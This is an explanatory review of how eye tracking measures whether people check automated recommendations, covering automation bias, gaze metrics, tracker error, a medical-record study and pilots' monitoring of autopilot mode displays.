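# Eye tracking as a measure of how people check automated displays and AI outputs

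## Automation bias and the basics of eye tracking

Eye tracking records where a person's eyes point from moment to moment. Eye tracking research goes back almost 150 years, according to *Application of Eye Tracking Technology in Aviation, Maritime, and Construction Industries* (Martinez-Marquez, Pingali and colleagues, 2021). One of its uses is to study people who work with an automated aid, meaning any system, AI or not, that gives its user a recommendation, alarm, mark or status. Such aids make mistakes, which users can often catch by looking at the raw data, such as an X-ray image, a patient's chart or a radar picture. Checking the aid's output against the raw data before relying on it is called verification, and an eye tracker can record part of it as it happens.

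A doctor might open an electrocardiogram, a record of the heart's electrical activity, on a screen and see that the software has labelled it "atrial fibrillation", an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. A few centimetres below the label, the trace shows evenly spaced beats with a small wave before each one, which is the pattern of a normal rhythm. If the doctor then prescribes a blood thinner, the question is whether they looked at the trace.

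Mistakes of this sort happen in practice. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted wrong computer readings of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, which led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners in 10%.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an aid's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on biased hiring software, quotes a formal definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, as the doctor with the electrocardiogram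 did. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a doctor prescribes two drugs without noticing that they interact dangerously, because the prescribing software raised no alert.

People also overlook things when they work without software, so researchers need a comparison with unaided work before they can attribute mistakes to the software. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment that made this comparison. When the software failed to raise alerts, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than they did without software. They also acted on false alerts. Overall, wrong output from the software raised prescribing errors by 86.6%, while correct output cut them by 58.8%, which explains why hospitals want these systems despite the risk.

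Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. For example, a plant operator who is busy with a logbook might glance at an automatic pressure control only once in half an hour because it has never failed. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency occurs when manual tasks, such as keeping the logbook, compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. The operator then notices a failure late or never. Even so, looking away may be sensible if the system is very reliable, a point that Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) take up in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*.

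Researchers disagree about how to identify complacency. Some infer it only when a person has missed a failure. Merritt and her co-authors find this somewhat circular, since it defines the behaviour partly by its assumed result. It also overlooks operators who rarely check the system but happen not to miss a failure. The alternative is to compare how often a person monitors the system with how often they should. An eye tracker can record how often they look, but the right rate is hard to settle.

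Complacency and automation bias overlap, and the literature does not divide them consistently. In an influential analysis of how people use automation, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley treated failures of monitoring and biased decisions as two results of overreliance, which they called misuse. Mosier's definition of automation bias includes both omission and commission errors. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. This division makes some sense, because wrong advice gives users a claim they could check, but when advice is missing they will find the problem only if they are watching the raw data without being prompted.

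### Why the decision does not show whether the user checked

A person's decision to agree with an aid looks the same whether or not they checked its output. Suppose software reads 95 of every 100 electrocardiograms correctly. A doctor who examines every trace and never errs will agree with 95 readings, while one who never looks at a trace will agree with all 100. Their decisions differ in only five cases, and outside an experiment people may not know which five.

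Cases where the aid is wrong are more informative, but they are also ambiguous. A doctor who accepts the false reading may never have looked at the trace, may have glanced at it and seen what the text led her to expect, or may have studied it carefully and misjudged it. A better screen layout might help a doctor who never looked, but it would do little for one who misjudged the trace and needs more practice with electrocardiograms. Rejecting a wrong reading doesn't prove that the doctor checked the trace either, because a doctor who distrusts the software may overrule it without looking.

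Linda Skitka and her colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, described two harmful effects of automated cues. People become less likely to seek out other diagnostic information and less likely to process all the information they have in complex ways. Eye tracking provides direct evidence about the first effect and indirect evidence about the second.

Asking people afterwards what they checked is cheaper than eye tracking, but memory is unreliable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly scenarios in which the automation created opportunities for both kinds of error. When the pilots later described how they had made their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been present. A pilot who sincerely reports having checked an instrument may be describing what they usually do.

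### How an eye tracker works

Most modern eye trackers are cameras that film the eye under infrared light, which people cannot see. *RELAY*, a paper that tests one tracker with an artificial eye, explains the optics. Light from a lamp to one side of the camera enters the pupil, and the inside of the eye absorbs most of it, so the pupil appears as a dark disc. The cornea, the clear front surface of the eye, reflects some of the light as a small bright spot. Software finds the centres of the disc and the spot in every image.

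The tracker uses the offset between the pupil and the bright spot. The pupil shifts relative to the spot when the eye turns, but the two shift together when the head moves slightly to one side and the eye does not turn. The offset therefore depends mainly on the direction of the eye and much less on the position of the head.

At this stage the tracker has only positions in a picture of an eye. Converting them into positions on a screen requires equations fitted to the individual user through calibration. The user looks at a series of markers at known positions, and the software adjusts the equations until the recorded offsets match those positions. *Eye tracker calibration* (Hooge, Hessels and colleagues, 2024) lists systems that use one, five, nine or thirteen markers. The user may then look at markers again for validation, while the software measures how far the estimated gaze falls from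 each one. This error is typically about half a degree of visual angle.

Some eye trackers sit under a monitor, which suits people who work at a desk. Others are built into virtual-reality headsets or worn as glasses. The glasses have one camera for the eye and another for the scene, and the software marks the wearer's gaze with a cross hair on the scene video, as *Synchronizing eye tracking and optical motion capture* describes. The glasses suit a cockpit, where the wearer turns between the instruments and the window.

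### Fixations, saccades and areas of interest

When a person looks at a display, their eyes rest on one spot, jump to another, and rest again. Each rest is called a fixation. It typically lasts about 200 to 300 milliseconds, and during it the person takes in detail. *Feedback beyond accuracy*, a study of reading, reports that fixations in reading typically last 200 to 250 milliseconds, though shorter and longer ones are not uncommon. Each jump is called a saccade. It lasts roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds, and Martinez-Marquez and his co-authors note that the transfer of visual information is suppressed during it. Researchers interested in what people took in therefore analyse the fixations and treat saccades mostly as the links between them.

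People have to move their eyes because sharp vision is confined to the fovea, a small patch at the centre of the retina. Acuity falls with distance from it. A doctor checking an ECG for a small wave before each heartbeat has to point the fovea at the trace, or very near it, and the tracker records where the eye is pointed.

A list of fixations contains only coordinates and times. To relate it to the display, the researcher draws regions called areas of interest, and software assigns fixations to them. For the electrocardiogram, one area would enclose the line of text and another the trace. The doctor's viewing then becomes a sequence such as text, trace, text, trace, with a duration for each visit. The order matters for studying verification because a user who goes back and forth between a recommendation and the data is probably comparing them. Heatmaps, which colour much-viewed regions red,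 don't show this order.

Drawing the areas takes judgement. In *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6*, Hooge, Nyström and colleagues (2026) point out that two laboratories could test the same hypothesis on the same picture, draw their areas differently and report different outcomes. They advise large areas where a display holds a few well-separated objects. Areas will generally be smaller in a dense display, because viewers must direct their gaze closer to an object to identify it. They also suggest rerunning the analysis with slightly different areas to see whether the result holds.

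### From where the eye points to what the mind takes in

Using gaze to measure checking relies on an assumption from research on reading. In *A theory of reading* (1980), the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter proposed that a reader's eye stays on a word for as long as the mind is working on it, which researchers call the eye-mind assumption. They also assumed immediacy, meaning that readers do all the work of understanding a word while they are looking at it. If both assumptions hold, the time spent looking at a word measures the mental effort spent on it. If they also hold for the electrocardiogram, the time spent looking at the trace would measure how much the doctor examined it.

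The evidence came from 14 students who read short passages from *Newsweek* and *Time*. As Thibadeau, Just and Carpenter report in *Real Reading Behavior*, the students looked longer at long words, rare words and important parts of the text, such as definitions. The psychologists' list of word and text properties accounted for 72% of the variation in average viewing time from word to word.

That number impressed people, but Kliegl, Olson and Davidson (1982), in *Regression analyses as a tool for studying reading processes*, gave reasons to find it less impressive. Kliegl had written a simulation that scattered fixations over a text semi-randomly, with no understanding of the words. Long words still collected more viewing time than short ones because they were bigger targets. The same must hold for a workplace screen. A large image will get more viewing time than a one-line recommendation even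 if the user's eyes wander, so comparing the raw times shows little about effort.

The assumption can fail in two ways, and both matter for verification. First, people can look at something without processing it. Most readers have reached the bottom of a page and realised they had no idea what it said. According to the 2026 guide by Hooge and colleagues, people in visual search experiments sometimes look at the object they are searching for, carry on searching and come back to it later. The doctor could likewise look at the trace while thinking about the next patient. Second, people can process something without looking at it for any longer. *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected* notes that in one leading model of eye movements in reading, working out a word's grammatical role often adds nothing to the time spent looking at it.

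People can also take in information without fixating it. Readers often skip words such as "the" and "of" and still understand the sentence. *Decision-making in information seeking on texts* explains that during one fixation, a reader of English can extract some information from about 3 or 4 characters to the left of the fixated point and 14 or 15 to the right. Researchers still disagree about whether readers process the words in that window one at a time or several at once. Similarly, an operator could see from the corner of the eye that a large warning light on a display is on, but the tracker would record no fixation on it.

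How far from the point of fixation people can identify an item depends on the display. An object that is easy to identify on its own becomes hard to recognise among neighbours, an effect called crowding. Crowding is stronger when the neighbours resemble the object, when they are close to it, and when the whole group is further from the point of fixation. It has little effect on a lone warning light but a strong effect on one number in a dense table of similar numbers, so a user probably has to look almost straight at that number to read it.

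Researchers can test this before a study using a simple method that Hooge and his co-authors recommend. The observer follows the tip of a capped pen with their eyes as the experimenter moves it away from the object, and says stop when they can no longer identify the object. Repeating this in several directions gives a rough outline of the zone within which a person can look and still identify the object. If a user's gaze never entered that zone, the researcher can conclude with some confidence that the user did not check the item. A user whose gaze did enter the zone could have checked the item but may not have done so.

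## Turning gaze into numbers on a decision-aid screen

To compare how people check an automated aid, researchers reduce each person's list of fixations to a few numbers. In a hypothetical example, a screen in an intensive care unit has three panels. One contains a recommendation (R) from the hospital's software to give the patient potassium. Another contains the raw data (D), a table of blood results with one test per row. The third contains the explanation (E) that the patient's potassium was low yesterday. The table shows that potassium is above the normal range today, so the recommendation is wrong, and following it could disturb the patient's heart rhythm.

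Two doctors, Anna and Ben, each make ten fixations on this screen, all of them a quarter of a second long. They look at the panels in this order:

- Anna: D D D D R R R R E E
- Ben: D R D R D R D R E E

### Measures of looking and checking

The simplest measure is the fixation count, the number of fixations in an area of interest. Anna and Ben each made four fixations on the data. Dwell share is the percentage of viewing time spent in one area. Every fixation here is equally long, so Anna and Ben both have a dwell share of 40% on the data. A researcher who compared only these two measures would conclude that they had used the screen in the same way.

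Even dwell share depends on what the researcher counts as viewing time. If Ben had also looked twice at the blank space between the panels, the data panel would account for 40% of the time he spent on panels but only 33% of his total time. Hooge and colleagues recommend labeling such fixations "none", which keeps them in the record and lets the researcher report either percentage.

Time to first look at the data is how long the user takes to first fixate on it. If the clock starts when the screen appears, both doctors score zero, because both begin with the table. If it starts when they first look at the recommendation, Ben takes a quarter of a second to reach the data and Anna never does. A user who never looks has no value for this measure, and leaving such users out of the average makes the group seem more diligent than it was.

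A return after the advice is a visit the user makes to the data after first looking at the recommendation. Ben makes three and Anna makes none. A cross-check is a gaze transition between the recommendation and the data, in either direction. Ben makes seven and Anna makes one, when her gaze moves from the table to the recommendation.

| Measure | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Fixations on the data | 4 | 4 |
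| Dwell share of the data | 40% | 40% |
| Time to first look at the data, from the start | 0 s | 0 s |
| Returns to the data after the advice | 0 | 3 |
| Cross-checks | 1 | 7 |
| Transition entropy | 0 bits | 0.41 bits |

Anna may have checked the advice without looking back at the table. She had read the table before she saw the recommendation, so she could have noticed the conflict if she remembered the potassium result. Ben may have gone back and forth because he kept losing his place in the table. In *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 eye-tracking studies and warn that frequent switching may mean that someone is combining two sources successfully or that their attention is split. They would infer verification only where the task or other evidence supports it, such as the doctor then rejecting the wrong advice.

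Cross-checks also accumulate with time, so slow users tend to have more of them than fast ones. Dividing by the total number of transitions helps correct for this. Ben then has seven out of eight and Anna has one out of two, a much smaller gap than between their raw counts. The layout can also affect the count. If the explanation is between the other two panels, a doctor comparing the recommendation with the table may pause on the explanation along the way. The record is then R, E, D, which contains no cross-check under the definition above.

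### Transition entropy

Transition entropy measures how unpredictable the next area is, given the current one. Researchers first leave out repeats inside an area, so that Anna's sequence becomes D R E and Ben's becomes D R D R D R D R E. The formula is:

H = −Σᵢ p(i) Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

Here i is the area the eyes leave and j is the area they go to. The term p(i) is the share of all transitions that start in i, and p(j|i) is the share of those transitions that end in j. The result is in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

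Ben makes eight transitions. Four start at the data and all go to the recommendation, so their uncertainty is zero. The other four start at the recommendation; three go to the data and one goes to the explanation. The uncertainty of this three-to-one split is −(0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25), or about 0.81 bits. Half of his transitions start at the recommendation, so his entropy is half of 0.81, or about 0.41 bits. The maximum on this screen is one bit, because with three areas and no repeats, each transition can go to only one of two places.

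Anna makes two transitions, each from a different area. Her entropy has to be zero, because a single departure from an area can't show any variety in where she looks next. Short recordings therefore tend to produce low values whatever the user is doing.

Entropy is also a poor substitute for counting cross-checks. If Ben had stopped before reading the explanation, he would still have made seven cross-checks, but his eye movements would have been perfectly regular, so his entropy would have been zero, the same as Anna's. On a screen with more panels, a user could look unpredictably among the explanation, the menu and the recommendation and have high entropy without looking at the data.

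Some researchers replace p(i) with the stationary distribution, which is the share of visits each area would receive in the long run if the user kept moving with the same probabilities. The two versions give similar results for a long recording of someone who keeps circulating among all the areas. But Ben never leaves the explanation, so he would stay there forever and his entropy would be zero instead of 0.41. Two papers that both report "transition entropy" may therefore not be comparable.

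### What half a degree does to a table row

All of these measures depend on the tracker placing each fixation in the right area, and trackers can err in accuracy or precision. Accuracy is how far recorded gaze lies from true gaze on average, and precision is how much repeated recordings of the same gaze scatter. A tracker that always places gaze half a degree too low is precise but inaccurate.

At a viewing distance of 65 cm, one degree of visual angle covers about 1.1 cm of the screen, so the typical error of half a degree moves the recorded gaze position by almost 0.6 cm. Suppose each row of the blood table is 0.6 cm high and Anna looks at the middle of the potassium row. If the error is downward, the tracker will place her gaze near the middle of the next row every time. If that row is sodium, the researcher will conclude that Anna read the sodium result and ignored the potassium.

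Scatter can also place looks in the wrong row, even when the tracker is right on average. Suppose recorded positions are normally distributed around the true one, with a standard deviation of half a degree both horizontally and vertically. Only about 40% of looks at the middle of the potassium row will be recorded in that row. For a panel measuring 2 by 2 degrees, or about 2.3 cm square, the figure is about 91%. If the tracker also shifts positions down by half a degree, only about 26% of looks at the potassium row will be recorded there, and 40% will be recorded in the row below. The figure for the panel will still be about 80%.

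An error in degrees therefore means little without the size of the thing that people are looking at. In *A Signal Detection Theory Approach to Evaluating Oculometer Data Quality*, written for NASA, Latorella, Lynn and colleagues (2013) argue that experimenters often care less about the exact error in pixels or degrees than about whether they can reliably tie a person's gaze to the areas that matter in the experiment.

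Jacob Orquin and Kenneth Holmqvist proposed in 2018 that even with a very accurate tracker, an area needs to be at least 3.2 degrees across to capture 80% of the fixations on it. On Anna's screen, that would be about 3.6 cm, or six rows of the table. Hooge and colleagues consider this too pessimistic, for two reasons. The calculation assumes that fixations spread evenly over an object, when they cluster near its centre. It also treats imprecision as shifting whole fixations, when it mostly shifts individual recordings, and a fixation is an average of many recordings.

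The second objection makes a large difference. A tracker that records gaze 60 times a second takes 15 recordings during a quarter-second fixation. If each recording is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of half a degree, and the errors are independent, their average is off by only about 0.13 degrees. About 96% of looks at the potassium row would then be assigned to it, instead of 40%. Real errors are not fully independent, so the benefit will be smaller. Averaging also does not reduce a constant shift of half a degree, so for a table of narrow rows, poor accuracy is usually a bigger problem than random error.

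### Size, margins and spacing

Hooge and his colleagues prefer an older rule from a textbook by Holmqvist and others, which sets the minimum size of an area at 1 to 1.5 degrees. An area one degree across tolerates an error of half a degree in any direction if the person looks at its centre. On the blood-results screen, 1 to 1.5 degrees covers roughly two or three rows, so the researcher cannot safely treat each row as an area. It is safer to draw one area around the whole table, and Hooge and his colleagues recommend coarse areas whenever the research question allows.

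Looks at the table as a whole often don't show whether a doctor has verified the advice. A doctor who goes back to the table three times to read the sodium result has made three returns and several cross-checks but has not checked the advice about potassium. To find out whether doctors look at the right row, the researcher has to change the screen. With the scatter assumed above, rows 1.5 cm high would keep about 80% of looks, but fewer rows would fit. Putting blank space around the potassium result would also work, although doctors might then notice it more readily than on their own hospital's crowded screen. An experiment with a very clear display may therefore overestimate how well people check in practice.

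Choosing a margin involves a similar conflict, because a wide margin around an object catches more of the fixations that belong to it but also more that belong to its neighbours. Orquin, Ashby and Clarke (2016), in *Areas of Interest as a Signal Detection Problem in Behavioral Eye-Tracking Research*, compare this problem to detecting a signal in noise. They reanalysed four published studies and ran a fifth to see how the size of the areas affected the results. The analysis worked better with no margin when objects were so close together that their fixations probably overlapped, and with margins of more than half a degree when objects were far apart.

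On the example screen, this suggests a margin of at least half a degree around each of the three panels and none around the rows. The panels then need a gap of at least one degree, a little over a centimetre, so that their margins don't overlap. Without the gap, a small error can produce cross-checks that never happened. Suppose Anna is reading the edge of the recommendation nearest the table, and the tracker places one of her four fixations inside the table:

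D D D D R R **D** R E E

The recording now shows three cross-checks instead of one, and a return to the data that she never made. Her dwell share for the data has risen only from 40% to 50%. Transition measures are more useful than dwell share for studying verification, but also more easily distorted.

In a survey by Orquin and colleagues, many researchers reported trying several sizes of area of interest when they analysed their data. Some may have been trying to balance missed fixations against false ones. But a researcher who tries five sizes and publishes only the one that gives a significant result has weak evidence, and readers can't easily tell the two practices apart. Researchers can remove this suspicion by setting the size before the experiment and also publishing the results for the other sizes. They can base the size on a pilot study or on their own tracker's validation error,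 which Hooge and colleagues regard as the absolute minimum for a margin.

### Calibration and drift

Validation gives the error for each session. Papers tend to report the average over all markers, which can hide a problem in one part of the screen. Trackers are generally more accurate near the centre than at the edges. If the potassium row is in the bottom left corner, the error at a marker near that corner is a better guide than the mean. Researchers can also move the most important data towards the centre, if the design of the real system allows it.

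Calibration also gets worse as a session goes on. Researchers often call this drift, though some, including Al Madi (2025) in *On the Validity and Benefit of Manual and Automated Drift Correction*, use the word for any gap between recorded and actual gaze. He lists head movements, changes in lighting and changes in pupil size among the causes. Changes in pupil size are a problem for research on medical screens, because pupils shrink when a white page of text replaces a dark X-ray, and the recorded gaze position may shift at the same moment.

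Al Madi describes four patterns of distortion in reading data, all of which could affect the blood table:

- Noise moves some fixations up and others down.
- Slope leaves one side of the screen correct and moves fixations on the other side up or down.
- Shift leaves the top line correct and moves fixations further on each line below it.
- Offset moves every fixation by the same amount.

If the recorded gaze positions were shifted downward, the results at the top of the table would look fine and might reassure the researcher, but a look at the bottom row could be recorded as outside the table.

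The usual precaution is a drift check between patients. The doctor looks at a marker in a known position, and if the recorded gaze is too far from it, the researcher recalibrates the tracker. Researchers can also correct the data afterwards. Al Madi tested how well this works by adding distortions to simulated recordings of reading, for which the true positions were known, and having people and algorithms try to restore the fixations to those positions. Experts did significantly better than the algorithms, and novices did about as well as the best algorithms. Different people's corrections also agreed closely, which is evidence against the common complaint that correction by hand is subjective.

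Those results may not carry over to a decision aid. People reading text mostly move along one line and then start the next, so a corrector can tell which line a row of displaced fixations came from. A doctor jumps around a table of blood results, so two fixations between the sodium and potassium rows could belong to either. A corrector who knows that potassium is the important result may be inclined to move them to that row. It would be safer if correctors didn't know which row matters or whether the doctor accepted the advice.

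Readers can judge these problems only if a study's authors describe what they did. *Minimal reporting guideline for research involving eye tracking (2023 edition)*, by Dunn, Alexander and colleagues (2023), provides a checklist of what to report. It covers the tracker's model and sampling rate, the lighting, any restriction of head movement, the calibration method, the remaining error, the data processing steps and the amount of lost data. Authors who used drift checks should also give the criterion for recalibrating. An example entry in the guideline describes a five-marker calibration and a four-marker validation, with an average remaining error of 0.8 degrees. On Anna's screen, that would be 0.9 cm, or one and a half rows.

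Dunn and his co-authors name a long review led by Holmqvist as the guideline's foundation, but Holmqvist, Örbom and colleagues (2023) withdrew that review in *Retraction Note*. A number of the review's statements rested on two of Holmqvist's earlier works, which, according to the note, the authors should not have used. A group of researchers and clinicians developed the guideline's checklist through several rounds of anonymous suggestions, discussion and voting, and the case for reporting calibration error does not depend on the review. But papers that cite the review for how much particular factors affect data quality need a different source.

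### Lost data and the definition of a fixation

Eye trackers can't detect the eye when people blink, turn away or move out of range. Dunn and colleagues define data loss as the share of position measurements that are missing or that the researcher has discarded as unusable. If a tracker should deliver 250 positions a second and delivers 225 usable ones, the loss is 10%.

A small loss can have a large effect on the measures of checking. Suppose the tracker misses Ben's third fixation, when he first returns to the data:

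D R _ R D R D R E E

His dwell share for the data falls only from 40% to 33%, but his cross-checks fall from seven to five, because the lost fixation was part of two of them. The timing of the losses also matters. A doctor who leans forward to read a small number may move out of the tracker's range at that moment, and the record will then miss the look the researcher most wanted to see. A 10% loss is more worrying if it coincides with looks at the table than if it is spread evenly over the session.

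Researchers also have to decide what counts as a fixation. A common method calculates the eye's speed from each recorded position and the one before it. Movement above a threshold speed counts as part of a saccade, and slower movement counts as part of a fixation. *Clinicians’ Visual Attention During Suicide Screening Encounters*, a study of five primary care providers who wore eye-tracking glasses, used a threshold of 30 degrees per second and a minimum fixation length of 100 milliseconds. Another method skips the speed calculation and counts a group of recorded positions as a fixation if they stay close together for long enough.

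Poor precision interferes with the first method. In one example that Dunn and colleagues quote, successive gaze positions typically differed by 0.3 degrees. On a tracker that records 60 positions a second, that difference looks like a movement of 18 degrees per second, even if the eye is still. With a threshold of 20 degrees per second, slightly larger differences would break one long fixation into several short ones. This would raise the fixation count, and the software might then delete the fragments for being too short.

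The minimum duration can change a study's conclusion. If Ben's looks at the table had lasted only 150 milliseconds each, perhaps enough for him to reread a number he already knew, a minimum of 100 milliseconds would keep them all and give seven cross-checks. A minimum of 200 milliseconds would delete them, leaving four looks at the recommendation and two at the explanation, and he would appear to have accepted the advice without looking at the data. A low minimum, however, also counts moments when the eyes merely paused on the way to somewhere else. As with the size of areas, the best safeguard is to choose a value in advance and check whether the result holds with a different one.

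### The Pittsburgh study of a medical-record screen

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh used many of these methods on a realistic screen. They wanted to build software that highlights the most relevant parts of a patient's record, and to train it they needed to know which parts physicians found relevant. Asking physicians to mark them by hand is slow, so in *Evaluation of eye tracking for a decision support application*, Visweswaran, King and colleagues (2021) tested whether an eye tracker could supply the same information.

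Eleven critical care physicians reviewed the records of 178 intensive care patients. They first read about a patient's earlier course, then saw a further 24 hours of data and prepared to present the case at morning rounds. During this second step, a Tobii EyeX, a cheap tracker made for computer games, recorded their gaze 60 times a second. Afterwards, checkboxes appeared next to the vital signs, test results, drugs and other items, and the physicians ticked the ones they considered relevant. The researchers treated items with long dwell times as relevant and compared them with the items the physicians had ticked.

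The best accuracy was 69%, the best precision 53% and the best recall 48%. Accuracy here is the share of all items on which gaze and ticks agreed. Precision is the share of items identified from gaze that the physician had also ticked, and recall is the share of ticked items that were identified from gaze. In tests of eye trackers, accuracy and precision have different meanings and are measured in degrees.

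An accuracy of 69% is about what a method would achieve by ignoring the eye tracker and labeling every item irrelevant. The method with the best precision also had an accuracy of 69%, and those two figures imply that physicians ticked about a third of the items. Labeling every item irrelevant would therefore have been 67 to 69% accurate, though it would not have found any relevant items.

Some of the disagreement must come from the tracker, but much of it probably does not, because physicians have to look at a result to discover that it is unimportant and can recognise an important one in a single short fixation. *Eye-tracking for clinical decision support*, an earlier study of the same approach, tested more directly how accurately gaze was assigned to items on the screen and found 88% accuracy across six participants. The gap between 88% and 69% roughly indicates how much harder it is to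 infer what a physician thought of an item than to establish that they looked at it, although the two studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison.

Visweswaran and colleagues also compared five ways of processing the gaze data. The simplest added up all the recordings that fell on an item, without identifying fixations, and was as accurate as the method based on eye speed. The definition of a fixation may therefore matter little for measuring total viewing time. Another method allowed for the tracker's error by dividing each recording among neighbouring items, according to how likely the physician was to be looking at each one. It had the highest recall but lower precision than the simple method, so it missed fewer looks but counted more false ones, as happens with a wider margin.

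The tracker suited the task reasonably well. *Evaluation of the Tobii EyeX Eye tracking controller and Matlab toolkit* recommends it for monitoring simple eye movements. King, Cooper and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Eye Tracking to Prioritize Relevant Medical Record Data*, consider it good enough to show whether someone looked at a region of the screen, but not to record every fixation as they read a paragraph. Each item's area of interest moved as the screen scrolled, so they recorded the position of every item along with the time and matched these records to the gaze data afterwards.

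King and his co-authors also discarded 44 of the 178 cases, about a quarter, because the physician's head had been out of the tracker's range or the physician had accidentally skipped the ticking. In the other 134, they counted an item as viewed if the physician had looked at it for at least 250 milliseconds. They then trained one set of models on these looks and another on the ticks, and tested both on new cases. Across 68 pairs of models they found no significant difference in performance, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the two kinds of training data are equally good.

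A model can learn from such noisy data because it is trained on many cases, and some of the errors cancel out. This doesn't help a researcher who wants to know whether a doctor checked a particular potassium result before accepting a particular piece of advice.

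## Airline pilots and autopilot mode displays

In a flight simulator, researchers can find out whether a pilot checked a particular item at a particular time, because they decide when the item changes and know what the pilot should do about it. Accident investigators rarely have this advantage. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, cites a review by the International Civil Aviation Organization of 24 accidents in which crews flew into the ground with the aircraft under control. The organization concluded that in half of them the crew "did not monitor properly", but investigators of such accidents normally have no record of where the pilots were looking.

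### What the mode display shows

The automation that flies an airliner works in modes, such as holding an altitude or following a planned descent. Modern systems typically have more than 20 modes. The flight mode annunciator, a strip of abbreviations at the top of the main flight screen, shows which modes are controlling the aircraft's sideways path, vertical path and speed. The strip is the output of an automated aid, while the airspeed, altitude and tilt shown on the same screen are raw data.

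A wrong mode matters because pilots rely on what they believe the automation is doing. In HOLD mode, for instance, the autothrottle does not manage airspeed, so a pilot who thinks it does may let the aircraft become dangerously slow.

The doctors in the potassium example could find the software's mistake in the blood table. A pilot in cruise may have no comparable way to spot a wrong mode, because the aircraft can hold its altitude equally well whether or not its current mode will start the descent on time. The altimeter shows the problem only when the descent fails to begin. Until then, the pilot has to read the mode label and know what it implies.

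### Twenty pilots and a descent that did not start

Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens studied this problem in *Pilots' monitoring strategies and performance on automated flight decks* (2007). Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots each flew for an hour in a full simulator. The researchers recorded the pilots' gaze and actions and tested their knowledge of the automation.

According to Sarter, the pilots spent 31% of their time looking at the main flight screen but 2.5% looking at the mode strip. Their glances at the strip lasted 0.40 seconds on average, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on that screen. The strip shows a few abbreviations that take little time to read and may stay the same for long periods, so these figures alone don't prove that the pilots neglected it.

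The researchers therefore made the strip show a mode that did not belong in that phase of flight, once in the climb and twice in the descent, without changing how the aircraft flew. Each time, 10 to 12 pilots fixated on the strip, but only one pilot, on one of the three occasions, noticed that the mode was wrong. However, the pilots had little reason to intervene, because the aircraft was behaving normally. A pilot who noticed the error, checked the altimeter and carried on without comment would be hard to distinguish from one who noticed nothing.

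In another event, which had real consequences, the pilots had to enter a new cruise altitude into the flight computer. The automation then switched to VNAV ALT, a vertical navigation mode that holds the altitude. In this mode the aircraft will not start descending at the planned point unless the pilot takes an extra step. The pilots needed to switch it to VNAV PTH, which follows the planned path, before they reached that point.

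Mumaw and Billman (2023), in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, report that four of the 20 pilots made sure they were in the right mode in time. Of the other 16, nine fixated the VNAV ALT label but did not act on it, and seven neither fixated it nor acted.

Nine pilots looked at the label but missed the problem, and a researcher who treated a look as verification would have given them credit for it. If all four pilots who acted had also looked at the label, then 4 of the 13 who looked, or 31%, acted. The share is lower if any of the four acted without looking.

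The numbers are too small to show whether gaze helped to identify the pilots who caught the error. Even if all four of those pilots were among the 13 who looked, rather than the 7 who didn't, that would happen by chance about 15% of the time if looking made no difference.

### Why nine pilots looked and did nothing

Some of the nine may have looked at the label without taking it in. Others may have read "VNAV ALT" without knowing that this mode would prevent the descent. A pilot may also have understood the problem, decided to fix it nearer the descent point and then forgotten. All of these pilots could produce the same gaze record, but a more conspicuous label would do little for one who needs teaching or a reminder.

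The knowledge tests, in which the researchers asked the pilots how each VNAV mode behaves, help to separate these explanations. A pilot who can't explain VNAV ALT would probably have left it on even after reading the label carefully. If a pilot explains it correctly, ignorance is a less likely cause, though people can know something in an interview and fail to think of it in flight.

Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why it had stayed level. A pilot who had understood the mode and merely put off changing it would be more likely to realise what they had forgotten, so many of these pilots probably either did not notice the mode or did not understand it. The label would still have been there to read, so their continued confusion points to gaps in their knowledge. Mumaw and Billman leave both possibilities open for the nine who looked. The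 2007 study attributed the problem to pilots' incomplete knowledge of complex modes and to displays that made the automation's behaviour hard to see.

The length of a look may also indicate how much a pilot took in. Sarter describes an experiment by Diez and colleagues (2001), who interrupted five pilots during simulated flights and asked them to recall what the instruments had shown. The pilots remembered altitude and airspeed well. They often knew that some mode was active but could not say which, especially for the VNAV modes. They tended to look 200 to 300 milliseconds longer at the items they later recalled correctly. Five pilots are too few to set a threshold, but the result fits the idea that a pilot can see in a short glance that a label is present without reading it.

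Some researchers hope to use microsaccades, tiny involuntary eye movements that occur during a fixation, to tell whether people have noticed what they are looking at. Sarter considers the approach unproven, and it needs trackers that record about 1,200 times a second.

### The case against gaze as the only measure

Mumaw and Billman argue that airlines and researchers should not judge pilots' awareness by eye tracking alone. They base this partly on their interpretation of data from the 2007 study, which Mumaw helped run, but they also draw on other research.

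Casner and Schooler (2015) found in *Vigilance impossible* that pilots' minds sometimes wander from what their eyes are fixating on to something else, such as a holiday or a family matter. Pilots may also stare at a display while they concentrate on a complicated radio instruction.

Another reason is that a pilot can notice through peripheral vision that the altitude scale is moving quickly or that the other pilot is reaching for a lever. Peripheral vision matters less for the mode strip, since a pilot needs fairly sharp vision to tell VNAV ALT from VNAV PTH.

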